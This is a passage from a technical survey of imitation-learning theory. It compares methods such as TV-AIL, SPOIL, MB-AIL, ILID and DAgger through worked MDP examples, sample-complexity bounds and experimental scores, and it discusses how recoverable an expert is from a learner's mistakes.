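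With a single recording, the matching loss at each step is twice the probability that the learner's state or action differs from the recorded one. TV-AIL therefore maximises the expected number of steps on which the learner matches the recording in both state and action. A step in the bad state adds the same amount to the loss as a step in an unrecorded good state.

At step 1, TV-AIL copies the expert in s¹ for every q. In s² it has no recorded action to copy, and its choice there doesn't affect the loss at step 1, so step 2 decides. If it takes the expert's action in s², it is in s¹ at step 2 with probability 0.5, which gives a loss of 1. If it takes the other action, that probability is

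0.25 + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.75 − q/2,

which gives a loss of 0.5 + q. TV-AIL picks the expert's action only if q exceeds 0.5.

For q = 0.3, the loss is 1 for the expert's action and 0.8 for the wrong one, so TV-AIL picks the wrong action. If rewards are as in an RBAS MDP, TV-AIL's expected gap is about 0.78 out of 2 points. BC, which picks either action in s² with equal probability, has a gap of about 0.51. The single recording is in s¹ at step 2, although the expert is there only half the time. The wrong action has the lower loss because it reproduces this accidental excess better than the expert's action does.

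More accurate frequencies reduce the error. Suppose ten recordings all happen to start in s¹, and six of them are in s¹ at step 2. With q = 0.3, the best match takes the wrong action in s² 40 per cent of the time instead of always. If five of the ten are in s¹ at step 2, the recorded frequencies are exact for that step, and the best match always takes the expert's action. This holds even for q = 0, because the wrong action would then put the learner in s¹ too often.

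With one recording, the one-step scoring rule, which picks the action most likely to lead to a recorded state, has the same threshold because the expert's action scores 0.5 and the other scores 1 − q. With the ten recordings, both good states occur at step 2, so the expert's action scores 1 and the rule chooses correctly for any positive q. Here the rule does better than TV-AIL because it does not use the inaccurate frequencies.

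For the scoring rule, it is easy to say how large the margin μ must be. Let u be the probability that the expert's action leads from the current state to a state missing from the recordings. The expert's action then scores 1 − u. A wrong action scores at most 1 − μ, because it leaves the expert-reachable set with probability at least μ. The rule is therefore certain to choose correctly when

μ > u.

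So the margin has to exceed the sampling error. In the MDP with 19 equally likely good states, u is 18/19 after one recording, and only a margin above about 0.95 guarantees the right choice. After ten recordings u averages about 0.58, and after fifty about 0.07. If a robot topples three times in ten after a wrong action, the margin is 0.3, and about 23 recordings are enough on average. Fewer may be enough, because the condition covers the worst case, in which the wrong action always leads to recorded states when it doesn't topple the robot.

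Even a margin of 1 may not be enough for TV-AIL if the learner can return from the bad state, b. In a modified example, the expert's action keeps the learner in its current good state with probability 0.9 and moves it to the other good state with probability 0.1. The wrong action always leads to b, but every action in b leads to s¹. An episode lasts three steps, and the only recording stays in s¹ throughout.

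If the learner starts in s² and follows the expert, it will probably still be in s² at step 3. The wrong action takes it through b to s¹, where the recording is. The total loss over steps 2 and 3 is 2 for the expert's action and 1.28 for the wrong one, so TV-AIL takes the wrong action and gets no reward for two of the three steps. The scoring rule avoids this mistake because it depends only on the next state, and the wrong action cannot lead directly to s¹. The clause that bad states are absorbing therefore matters more for TV-AIL than for the scoring rule.

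### Several safe actions and experts who randomise

Xu and colleagues mention, without details, an extension to several safe actions and a randomising expert. This extension requires rewards that depend only on the state. Two further calculations show why this condition is needed and how strictly to read it.

First, suppose the reward depends on the action. Add to the MDP with 19 good states a third action that has the same transitions as the expert's but earns nothing. With one recording, matching still avoids the action that leads to b, but in an unrecorded state it can't tell the two safe actions apart. It is in such a state 18 times out of 19 and picks the unrewarded action half the time, so it loses about 474 of 1,000 points. This loss grows with H, as it does with isolated absorbing states.

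Second, even when the reward depends only on the state, the learner's loss can grow with H if some good states earn more than others. Suppose there are two good states, and only s² earns a reward. The expert's action leads to either state with probability 1/2, and a second safe action always leads to s¹. The expert's action is optimal. With one recording, whenever the learner and the recording are in different states and the recording goes to s¹ next, TV-AIL takes the second action to rejoin it. In the long run, the learner spends about 40 per cent of its time in s², compared with the expert's 50 per cent, so it loses about one point every ten steps. A bound that doesn't grow with H therefore needs a stronger condition, such as equal rewards in all good states.

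An expert who randomises among safe actions never visits the bad state b, but one who occasionally takes an unsafe action does, which puts b in the expert-reachable set. If even one recording contains b at the next step, an action that leads to b with certainty gets the highest possible score, 1, so the scoring rule no longer penalises it. Matching is less sensitive because it accounts for how often the expert visits each state. If one recording in a hundred ends up in b, matching gives the learner a reason to go there in only about one per cent of episodes.

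### Assuming structure in value functions instead

If nothing is known about what wrong actions do, a learner needs some other connection between recorded and unrecorded states. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, look for one in value functions. For a policy π, the function Q^π(s,a) gives the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. An MDP is linearly Q^π-realizable if, for every policy π,

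Q^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ^π⟩,

where φ(s,a) is a list of d features that the learner knows and θ^π is a list of d weights that it doesn't. The assumption restricts transitions and rewards together, and it applies to all policies rather than just the expert's. It doesn't require wrong actions to lead anywhere in particular. The learner has only recordings, with no knowledge of the transitions and no chance to practise.

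The method is based on an identity called the performance-difference lemma. The gap between the expert and a policy π is proportional to the average, over states and actions from the expert's own behaviour, of

Q^π(s,a) − Σ_{a'} π(a'|s) Q^π(s,a').

This is how much better the expert's action is than π's choice if π takes over afterwards. The recordings supply the states and expert actions for the average, so the only unknown is Q^π. Because the learner knows that Q^π is linear in the features, it can look for a policy whose average difference is small under every linear function of bounded size. The true Q^π is one of these functions, so the actual gap must be small too.

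The algorithm, SPOIL, starts from a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions. In each round, it finds the function Q that scores the recorded actions highest relative to the current policy's actions. It then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After many rounds, it returns the policy from one round chosen at random. The features are defined in every state, so the update also changes the policy in states that don't appear in the recordings.

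How much this helps depends on the number of features. In a finite MDP, one feature per state-action pair always satisfies the assumption, but a recorded state then provides no information about any other state, and SPOIL's policy stays uniform in unrecorded states, as BC's does. The same problem arises with isolated absorbing states if the expert's action could be anything in each state. A linear function can represent every such pattern only if it has at least as many features as states.

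Moulin and colleagues work with episodes of unlimited length, in which a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. To keep the expected loss in total discounted reward below ε, SPOIL needs on the order of

d / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

independent state-action pairs from the expert, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the expert's policy is, whereas guarantees for BC usually grow with the size of the class of policies the expert might follow. But it implies a loss that grows with the square of the effective horizon, so unlike the result for RBAS MDPs, it doesn't remove the penalty for long episodes. If the value functions belong to a known class that need not be linear, the requirement rises to order 1/ε⁴, and finding the best Q in each round may be computationally hard.

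In experiments on a random MDP with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features, SPOIL performed well with both a simple linear expert and a neural-network expert. BC did much worse with the neural-network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. SPOIL also outperformed BC on the standard control tasks CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, although it used approximate updates there instead of exact ones. Moulin and colleagues point out that the random MDP was much simpler than the class of neural-network policies, and they expect BC to do better when the environment is more complicated than the policy class.

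## How can the idea be used when the transitions are unknown?

SPOIL does not need the transitions because it assumes structure in the value functions. The scoring rule and TV-AIL do need them. A learner without them can find out where each action leads by practising in the environment. If practice is too dangerous or expensive, the learner may be able to use recordings of non-experts instead.

### Learning the transitions by practice

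A learner that practises without rewards cannot tell which transitions will matter, so it needs a model of the environment that is accurate for every policy and every reward function. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu et al., 2023) uses RF-Express, an exploration method from 2021, to build this model. RF-Express counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state at each step, and it estimates the transition probabilities P from the states that followed. It also gives every action an uncertainty score, which is high if the learner has rarely tried the action or if the action probably leads to states where the scores are high. In each practice episode, the learner takes the action with the highest score at every step, and it stops practising when the score at the start of the episode is low enough.

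The learner then runs distribution matching inside the estimated model. Its imitation gap is at most

2ε_EST + 2ε_RFE + ε_OPT.

Here ε_EST is the error in the learner's estimate of the expert's state-action distribution, summed over all steps. ε_RFE is the largest possible error in any policy's total reward when it is computed with the estimated model, and ε_OPT is how far the learner's match falls short of the best one available in that model. The model error counts twice because the learner's policy can earn more reward in the model than in the real environment, and the expert's policy can look like a poor match in the model. If each of the three errors is 0.2, the gap is at most one point.

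Practice can also reduce ε_EST. MB-TAIL, a version of TAIL for unknown transitions, uses practice where TAIL computes from P. It copies the expert's actions from half of the recordings and runs the resulting policy in the environment. As long as an episode stays among the states in that half, it is as informative as another demonstration. The rest of the estimate works as in TAIL.

According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, MB-TAIL needs on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/ε demonstrations and H³|S|²|A|/ε² practice episodes to bring the gap below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. MIMIC-MD needs the same order of demonstrations when the transitions are known, so practice can replace knowledge of P without increasing that order. The older matching method OAL needs on the order of H²|S|/ε² demonstrations and H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² practice episodes.

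These guarantees don't assume anything about wrong actions, and they require many practice episodes. For the RBAS MDP with 19 good states, one bad state, two actions and 1,000 steps, the formula for MB-TAIL gives 800 billion practice episodes for a gap of one point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A rough count, which does not come from a paper, shows how much a learner could save if it knew that the MDP was an RBAS MDP. Suppose it has one recording, all good states are equally likely after each expert action, and it has already worked out the expert's actions before step h. It follows them to step h, arrives in a random good state, tries one of the two actions at random and looks at the next state. If this is the recorded state for step h+1, the action must be the expert's, since a wrong action always leads to the bad state. The expert's action in any particular good state is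 confirmed this way about once in 19 × 2 × 19 = 722 episodes. Confirming it in all 18 unrecorded good states takes about 2,500 episodes on average, or about 2.5 million for 999 steps. The learner then has the same expected gap as the scoring rule with known transitions, about 0.47 points.

The saving depends on the margin being 1. If a wrong action occasionally leads to the recorded state, reaching that state once no longer identifies the expert's action, and the learner has to compare how often each action leads there.

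### Exploring and matching at the same time

Exploring the whole environment in advance is wasteful if the expert uses only a small part of it. MB-AIL, the method proposed in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explores while it learns to match the expert. In each round, it runs its current policy once and adds the observed transitions to its data. It updates its reward function so that the expert's recordings receive more reward than the learner's own episodes. It then keeps every transition model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with whichever predicts the most reward. This optimism leads the learner to parts of the environment where the data leave the transitions uncertain. At the end, MB-AIL returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

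The guarantee covers large and continuous state spaces, provided that the true transitions belong to a known class 𝒫 and the true reward to a known class ℛ. Ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the number of practice episodes is of order

(1 + σ²(d log|𝒫| + log|ℛ|)) / ε².

Here σ² is the largest possible variance of an episode's total reward, and d measures how many different situations the learner may have to try before models that agree on the data must also agree elsewhere. The horizon appears only in logarithmic factors, but this is with rewards scaled so that a whole episode earns at most 1. If an episode could earn 1,000 points before scaling, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to ten points.

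The paper also proves that some practice is necessary when demonstrations are scarce. In its hardest MDPs, the first action determines whether the learner spends the rest of the episode in its starting state or in a failure state. With N demonstrations, any method needs at least on the order of σ²(log|𝒫|)²e^(−N)/ε² practice episodes on some MDP of this kind. The factor e^(−N) is below 0.0001 for ten demonstrations, so the bound is informative only for very small N.

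In experiments with simulated robots and 64 expert trajectories per task, MB-AIL scored 5,816 points on the Humanoid task, compared with 5,885 for the expert and 343 for BC. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it scored 4,170, slightly below the 4,238 of OPT-AIL, an earlier method that also learns through practice. These scores are averages over three runs.

### A fixed reward for copying the expert

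MB-AIL must keep changing its reward function, because a reward that exposes the learner's current faults becomes useless once the learner has corrected them. This kind of training is often unstable when both the reward and the policy are neural networks. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a simpler method, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019 without a guarantee. The learner receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in a recorded state and takes the action the expert took there, and 0 otherwise. This reward never changes, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it, and the learner needs no separate model of the transitions.

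In an unrecorded state, no action gives an immediate reward, so the learner prefers actions that soon bring it to states where it can copy the expert. In an RBAS MDP, this preference is enough to find the expert's action at every step before the last, because any other action permanently ends the rewards.

Ciosek's guarantee is for a different setting, a finite MDP that runs forever, where performance means average reward per step. The expert must be deterministic. In the proof, the expert earns an artificial reward of 1 in every recorded state, so its average reward is nearly 1 if it rarely visits unrecorded states. A learner that maximises this reward earns at least as much on average, so it must agree with the expert on nearly every step.

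Agreement alone is not enough if the learner spends its time in states the expert seldom visits. But if the learner rarely disagrees, most of its steps fall in long runs of agreement, during which its distribution over states approaches the expert's. The speed of this approach is measured by the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the expert's distribution over states is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. Averaged over a run of ℓ steps, the learner's expected reward is at most 4τ/ℓ below the expert's.

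To guarantee a loss of at most η per step with probability at least 1 − p, Ciosek requires

max{800|S|, 450 log(2/p)} · τ³/η²

recorded steps. For 20 states, a mixing time of 2 and η = 0.1, this is 12.8 million recorded steps at any ordinary confidence level. A loss of 0.1 per step still amounts to 100 points over 1,000 steps.

The theorem also requires that both the expert and the learner can get from every state to every other and do not move through the states in a fixed cycle. An absorbing bad state violates this condition, so Ciosek's theorem doesn't cover RBAS MDPs, even though the reward identifies the right actions in them.

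The fixed reward has one advantage over TV-AIL because it ignores how often the expert visits each state. In the two-step example with ten recordings, TV-AIL sometimes took the wrong action in s² to reproduce an accidental 6/4 split. A learner with the fixed reward always takes the expert's action there, because it can earn 1 in either good state at step 2 and the wrong action might lead to neither. But with only one recording, maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising TV-AIL's loss, so both methods make the same mistakes.

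The method cannot reproduce an expert who randomises. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so maximising the reward never requires a random one. Ciosek points out that the same limitation applies to every reduction that uses a fixed reward and solves only one reinforcement-learning problem.

### Imperfect recordings instead of practice

In healthcare and driving, letting a learner practise may be too dangerous. But a car company with only a few recordings of excellent drivers may have many recordings of ordinary ones. The ordinary recordings show where many actions lead, including actions an expert would not take. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* proposes a method for using such recordings, called ILID (offline imitation learning with imperfect demonstrations).

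ILID rests on the hypothesis that, in a state the expert recordings don't cover, an action that leads to a known expert state is better than a random action if the learner knows nothing else. This could hold even if the expert would do something quite different in that state, so the hypothesis doesn't require the expert's own action to be the one most likely to lead to a known expert state.

To support the hypothesis, the paper analyses an idealised case in which the transitions are deterministic and the expert is deterministic and optimal. Transitions, rewards and policies are the same at every step. The learner has N expert trajectories and M extra transitions. Each extra transition starts in a state drawn from the starting distribution ρ and leads to a state where one of the expert trajectories begins.

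The policy in the analysis, π̃, copies the expert in every recorded expert state. If it starts in a state where no expert recording starts, it takes the action that the extra data show for that state, if there is one. If the extra data show several actions, it chooses among them in proportion to their frequencies. In all other states, it chooses an action uniformly at random.

Because the transitions are deterministic, a learner that starts where a recording starts can replay it to the end. It can lose points only if it starts in a state where no recording starts, and then BC may lose all H points. The probability of such a start, the missing mass at step 1, is at most |S|/(eN) on average, where e ≈ 2.718, so BC's expected gap is at most |S|H/(eN).

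If the extra data cover the learner's starting state, π̃ can do better. It moves in one step to a state where a recording starts, then replays that recording one step late. The learner may lose up to one point because the episode ends before the recording's last step. It may also lose up to δ points because the recording starts in a worse state than the learner did, where δ is the largest difference between the total rewards that the expert would earn from two possible starting states. The total loss is therefore at most δ + 1 points.

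Theorem 4.2 combines these cases:

J(π^E) − E[J(π̃)] ≤ Hε_o + (δ+1)√(ε_e(1−ε_s)).

Here ε_e is the expected probability of a starting state that the expert recordings miss, ε_s is the same for the extra data, and ε_o is the expected probability of a starting state that both miss. Corollary 4.3 replaces these probabilities with quantities that depend on the amount of data:

J(π^E) − E[J(π̃)] ≤ |S|H/(e(N+M)) + (δ+1)√(|S|/(eN)).

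With unlimited extra data, the first term disappears. For |S| = 100, H = 1,000, N = 1,000 and δ = 1, the remaining bound is 2 × √0.0368, or about 0.38 points. BC's bound, |S|H/(eN), is about 36.8 points. Doubling the episode length doubles BC's bound but doesn't change the other bound, as long as δ stays the same.

The second term can be smaller still. Its square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the proof uses to bound the probability of a starting state that the expert recordings miss and the extra data cover. This probability cannot exceed ε_e, and using that bound directly gives (δ+1)|S|/(eN), or about 0.07 points in the example. This also avoids a step that treats the two datasets as independent, even though the extra transitions must lead to states where expert recordings begin. With this change and unlimited extra data, getting the gap below ε takes on the order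 of (δ+1)|S|/ε expert trajectories, whereas the paper's bound requires on the order of |S|/ε² for a fixed δ.

### Where the guarantee stops

The first term disappears only if every possible starting state has an action that leads straight to the start of an expert recording. Extra data can't help if the environment has no such action. In the example, if a tenth of the starting probability that the expert recordings miss belongs to states without such an action, the first term allows a loss of up to 3.7 points with any amount of data. With isolated absorbing states, no starting state has such an action unless an expert recording already starts there, so ILID's analysis offers no improvement on BC.

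The assumption that nothing depends on the step also matters, because π̃ replays recorded actions one step late. If the expert's action in a state changes from one step to the next, as it can in the general setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the recorded action may be wrong at the later step.

The bound also weakens as δ grows, and δ can grow with H. Suppose a learner has to get through a maze and earns one point for every step it spends at the exit. An expert who starts ten steps from the exit earns 990 points in 1,000 steps, and one who starts 400 steps away earns 600. Then δ is at least 390, and the bound with the square root is at least 75 points, twice BC's bound. The direct version gives about 14 points. If the learner instead earns a single point for reaching the exit, δ is at most 1.

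A large δ can also make the hypothesis false. For example, a starting state might have several actions, all but one of which lead to a region that gives a reward of one per step. The remaining action leads to a recorded starting state from which even the expert gets no reward. A learner that returns to the recorded state loses nearly all the available reward, while a random action usually leads to the rewarding region. Theorem 4.2 does not rule out this case, because it gives an upper bound on the loss from returning but does not compare that loss with the loss from guessing.

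Finally, the proof needs deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, a recorded action may have reached an expert state by luck. Suppose that, in the two-step example, the wrong action leads to a good state 70 per cent of the time, and the extra data contain both actions equally often in s². A learner that keeps only the transitions to recorded states, both of which occur at step 2, keeps every example of the expert's action and 70 per cent of the examples of the wrong one. If it imitates these examples, it takes the expert's action only 59 per cent of the time. More data don't improve this, because the learner discards the failures that would distinguish the two actions. The scoring rule uses the full probabilities and selects the expert's action.

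### From the theorem to a working method

Real robots rarely return to exactly the same state, and getting back to familiar territory usually takes more than one step. ILID therefore trains a classifier to recognise expert states. The classifier sees only the state, and ideally its output is

D_e(s) / (D_e(s) + D_u(s)),

where D_e(s) is the frequency of s in the expert recordings and D_u(s) its frequency in all recordings together. ILID treats a state as an expert state if the output is above 0.2, which means that the state is at least a quarter as frequent in the expert recordings as in the whole collection. Whenever an imperfect recording reaches such a state, ILID selects the 20 state-action pairs that came before it.

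Some of the selected actions may be poor. An ordinary driver might take a detour between two places on the expert's route, and a learner that imitated both drivers there would follow neither route properly. ILID avoids this by imitating the selected actions only in states that don't look like expert states. Near expert states, it uses a different weight that favours actions resembling the expert's.

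That weight comes from ISWBC, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023. ISWBC imitates all recordings but weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the expert data divided by its frequency in all the data. This removes many bad actions. But if the expert recordings don't include a state, every action in that state has weight zero, even one that leads straight back to the expert's route. The learner's behaviour there depends on how its neural network generalises from other states. ILID without its selected actions is identical to ISWBC, so comparing the two shows how much the selection adds.

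Another option is to learn a model of the transitions from the imperfect recordings and plan with it. The model can also learn from the failures that ILID's selection discards, so it can in principle handle random transitions. But the planner may choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong. For example, if the recordings never show what happens after a hard push, the model might predict that the robot stays upright when it would actually fall. MILO (Chang et al., 2021) therefore estimates where its model is inaccurate and lowers the learned reward for actions there. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* argues that such methods are hard to scale to complex observations and unstable to train. Its experiments include MLIRL, a later model-based method, but not MILO.

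The experiments cover 21 tasks, including simulated walking robots, mazes, a robot hand, kitchen work and control from camera images. Each task has 1,000 imperfect trajectories and between one and 25 expert ones. On the walking tasks, the imperfect trajectories come from random behaviour. The table shows a selection of the scores, which run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the expert and are averaged over three training runs.

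| Task | BC on expert data only | ISWBC | MLIRL | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | −15.6 | 27.1 | 35.9 | 62.7 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 16.7 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 68.9 |
| Large maze | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 39.8 |
| Hammering with a robot hand | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 51.0 |
| Four kitchen jobs in a row | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 29.9 |
| Lifting an object, from images | 48.5 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 90.4 |

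ILID had the highest score of the seven methods on every task except Hopper, where DWBC, another method that looks for actions resembling the expert's, scored 78.3. Averaged over all 21 tasks, ILID scored about 50, ISWBC about 18 and BC on the expert data about 9. The selected actions therefore account for most of ILID's advantage, although its average score was still only about halfway between those of random behaviour and the expert.

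The paper also varied how many earlier steps ILID selects, from 1 to 100. Performance improved as the number grew, then levelled off. ILID did worse when it imitated all the imperfect data instead of the selected part, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having more data. Training ILID took about 40 minutes, compared with 30 for BC.

ILID can only help if the imperfect recordings reach some of the expert's states, which the paper gives as its main limitation. When wrong actions are fatal, a random policy seldom stays in those states for long. In an RBAS MDP with two actions, it survives ten steps about once in a thousand episodes. If the expert's action doesn't depend on the step, many short recordings may still be enough, because the action that is right at step 2 is also right at step 200. Otherwise, 1,000 random trajectories contain almost no information about what to do after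 the first ten steps.

### Planning for many tasks

A model of the transitions can be reused when the task changes, whereas demonstrations of one task may not show how to do another. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about this advantage to support World Action Planner, their robot control system. They consider a set C of tasks with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards. A planner and an imitator each get K training episodes and must decide in advance how to divide them among the tasks. The planner explores without seeing an expert, while the imitator sees an expert's actions but no rewards.

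With finitely many states, the planner's loss on every task is at most of order

min{H, √(H⁵|S|²|A|/K)},

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of tasks does not appear, because each observed transition is useful for all of them. For any imitator, however, there is a set of tasks on which its average loss is at least of order min{H, H|S||C|/K}. A demonstration shows what to do only in its own task, so on average each task has just K/|C| useful demonstrations.

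The imitator's bound falls faster as K grows, so the planner has the advantage only when there are many tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at about

|C| = H⁴|S||A|/ε.

For ten steps, ten states, two actions and an allowed loss of one point, the threshold is 200,000 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The planner may overtake the imitator with far fewer tasks, because the threshold comes from comparing what the planner is guaranteed to achieve with the least that an imitator can lose in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues argue that robotics is a favourable case because people can ask a robot to do an open-ended list of jobs in the same workspace.

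The planner has an advantage in this theorem because it can calculate the reward of any task. Knowing where actions lead doesn't help it, since the MDPs that make imitation hard have only absorbing states. Zhang and colleagues show that if the planner had to learn each task's reward separately from samples, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. The result would also be different if all the tasks formed RBAS MDPs with the same good states. The shared transitions would then identify the expert's action in every task, and demonstrations of one task would help with the others.

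In a second theorem, neither learner is given the rewards. The theorem assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in known features of the states, actions and tasks, so the planner can estimate a new task's reward from other tasks. For some sets of tasks, a policy that scores actions with a low-degree polynomial in the task features cannot represent the best behaviour, however many demonstrations it has, because the best action changes too often as the task varies. A planner can avoid this problem by learning the transitions and rewards, which are simpler, and then computing the best action from them.

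World Action Planner divides the work in the same way, but its components are much less exact. A video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a proposed movement, and a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, assesses whether the predicted outcome would help complete the task. In simulations with objects in new positions, the system succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, compared with about 38 per cent for the same planner without the predicted videos and about 2 per cent for π0.5, a policy trained by imitation.

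Zhang and colleagues adapted the video model using a real robot arm's ten failed attempts to place a green can in a basket. The system then placed a green or a purple can successfully in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for the planner without predicted videos. A method that imitates successful behaviour could not have used those ten attempts, but the video model could still learn from them what the robot's movements do.

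## What changes if the expert can recover from mistakes?

A robot's failed attempts show what its movements do, but not what an expert would have done next. An expert who watches the learner can supply that information. How useful it is depends on how far an expert could still recover from the learner's mistakes.

Let Q^E_h(s,a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later choice. The recoverability constant is

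μ = max over h, s and a of [Q^E_h(s,π^E_h(s)) − Q^E_h(s,a)]₊,

where [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The usual symbol is μ, so from here on μ has this meaning, and the margin goes by its name. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, μ lies between 0 and H. If a missed turn costs a driver at most three points before the expert is back on the route, μ is 3. If a robot falls and nobody can get it up again, μ is close to H.

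The constant comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger and appeared at a conference in 2011. In that paper, the maximum is only over states that the learner visits. In later papers, it is usually over all states, including those that nobody visits.

### Labels for the states the learner reaches

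Forward training, an earlier method proposed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), shows most simply why an expert's labels help. It learns a separate policy for each step. To train the policy for step h, it runs the policies for the earlier steps, asks the expert what to do in the states they reach, and learns from the answers. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will face.

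The proof uses a chain of hybrid policies, as the proof for BC did, but in the opposite order. Let π^k follow the learner for the first k steps and the expert afterwards, so that π^0 is the expert and π^H is the learner. The neighbours π^(k−1) and π^k act alike before step k, and in both of them the expert takes over after it. They can earn different rewards only if the learner errs at step k, in a state that it reached by itself, and such an error costs at most μ. If the learner's error rate in its own states is ε on average, the gap is at most

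μ · (ε_1 + … + ε_H) = μHε,

where ε_k is the error rate at step k. In BC's chain, the learner stayed in control after its first error, so each error could cost all the remaining reward and the sum was of order H²ε. For 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and μ = 2, the two bounds are 0.2 points and 10 points.

But BC's ε is the learner's error rate in states the expert visits, while the ε in the new bound is its error rate in states it visits itself. Recordings of the expert don't measure the second rate, even when the expert could easily recover from every mistake. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example from Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training the previous item is always correct, but when the learner runs on its own, a wrong prediction becomes its next input. By Kääriäinen's formula, an error rate of 0.001 in training then leads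 to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 predictions, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. Here μ is only 1, because an expert who knew the sequence would get the next item right after a mistake, but the learner may not know how to do that.

Forward training is impractical for long episodes because it has to train H policies in order and cannot stop early. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) trains a single policy. It starts from ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, it runs its current policy, the expert labels every state the policy visits, and DAgger retrains on all the labels collected so far.

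Every new policy visits somewhat different states, so the usual guarantees for supervised learning do not apply. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as an online-learning problem. In each round, an algorithm chooses a policy, incurs a loss on the states that policy visits, and then revises the policy. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. If the average loss is low, at least one policy in the sequence has a low loss on the states it visits, and the chain argument applies to that policy.

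With unlimited trajectories per round and a strongly convex loss, DAgger needs on the order of μH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to guarantee that at least one policy in the sequence has a gap of at most μHε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. With only a few trajectories per round, this guarantee takes on the order of μ²H² rounds. ε_N can be higher than BC's error rate, because one policy has to fit the expert in all the states that the earlier, less accurate policies reached.

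### Fatal mistakes and cheap ones

In an RBAS MDP, any wrong action leads to a bad state that not even the expert can leave. A wrong action is therefore worth 0 points, while the expert's action in a good state at step h is worth H−h+1. The difference is largest at step 1, so μ = H and DAgger's bound is again H²ε. This agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' finding that queries don't help on their hardest MDP. With isolated absorbing states, a wrong action loses one point and changes nothing else, so μ = 1.

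These two cases suggest a trade-off between the two assumptions, though this is a synthesis of two lines of work and is not a stated theorem in either. When mistakes are unrecoverable, copying is dangerous, but a learner who knows the transitions can recognise a wrong action by where it leads. Copying is safer when mistakes are recoverable, but the learner may then be able to infer little from the resulting states about which action was right.

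One half of this is easy to prove. Let D be the total variation distance between the next-state distributions after the expert's action and after a wrong action a, that is, half the sum of the absolute differences. An action affects later rewards only through the next state, and at most H−h points remain after step h, so

Q^E_h(s,π^E_h(s)) − Q^E_h(s,a) ≤ 1 + (H−h)·D.

A first-step mistake that loses 31 points out of 100 must therefore have a D of at least 30/99, or about 0.3. A mistake that loses many points always affects the next state, though it need not lead outside the expert-reachable set. In the four-state MDP of Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, moving to state 4 instead of state 3 makes D equal to 1 and can lose nearly all of the episode's reward. The expert visits both states, so the margin is still zero.

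A variant of the earlier example with two good states and a bad state b shows that the other half is only a tendency. The expert's action earns 1 and leads to either good state with equal probability. A wrong action earns nothing and leads to b with probability q, and otherwise to a random good state. No action in b earns a reward, and how long the learner stays there varies between rows of the table. Since the expert never visits b, the margin is q, and μ is 1 plus q times the expected number of steps spent in b. The table gives the expected losses over 100 steps for a learner that has one recording and may use a different policy at each step. The scoring rule picks the action most likely to lead to a recorded state, using the exact transition probabilities.

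| Effect of a wrong action | Margin | μ | Loss of BC | Loss of the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leads to b, permanently | 1 | 100 | 97 | 0.25 |
| Leads to b one time in 100, permanently | 0.01 | 2 | 34 | 0.25 |
| Always leads to b, for one step | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't affect the next state | 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The first and last rows fit the trade-off. The third does not, because its mistakes do little harm but are easy to detect. The second and third rows have nearly the same μ, although wrong actions are a hundred times easier to detect in the third. In the second row, the expert's action scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.495, so a learner that had to estimate the transitions by practice would need tens of thousands of tries to tell them apart. μ therefore measures the average harm of a mistake and shows little about how easy the mistake is to detect.

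### Has the expert been there too?

Whether copying is safe also depends on whether the expert has visited the states that mistakes lead to. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use this condition to divide imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the learner's limited ability to represent the expert's policy. In one example, a car receives its previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the car learns to repeat its previous action and keeps braking after it brakes once by mistake.

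In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data ε falls to zero and BC recovers the expert.

In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. In the worst case, the learner then cannot avoid a loss of order H²ε unless it can query the expert.

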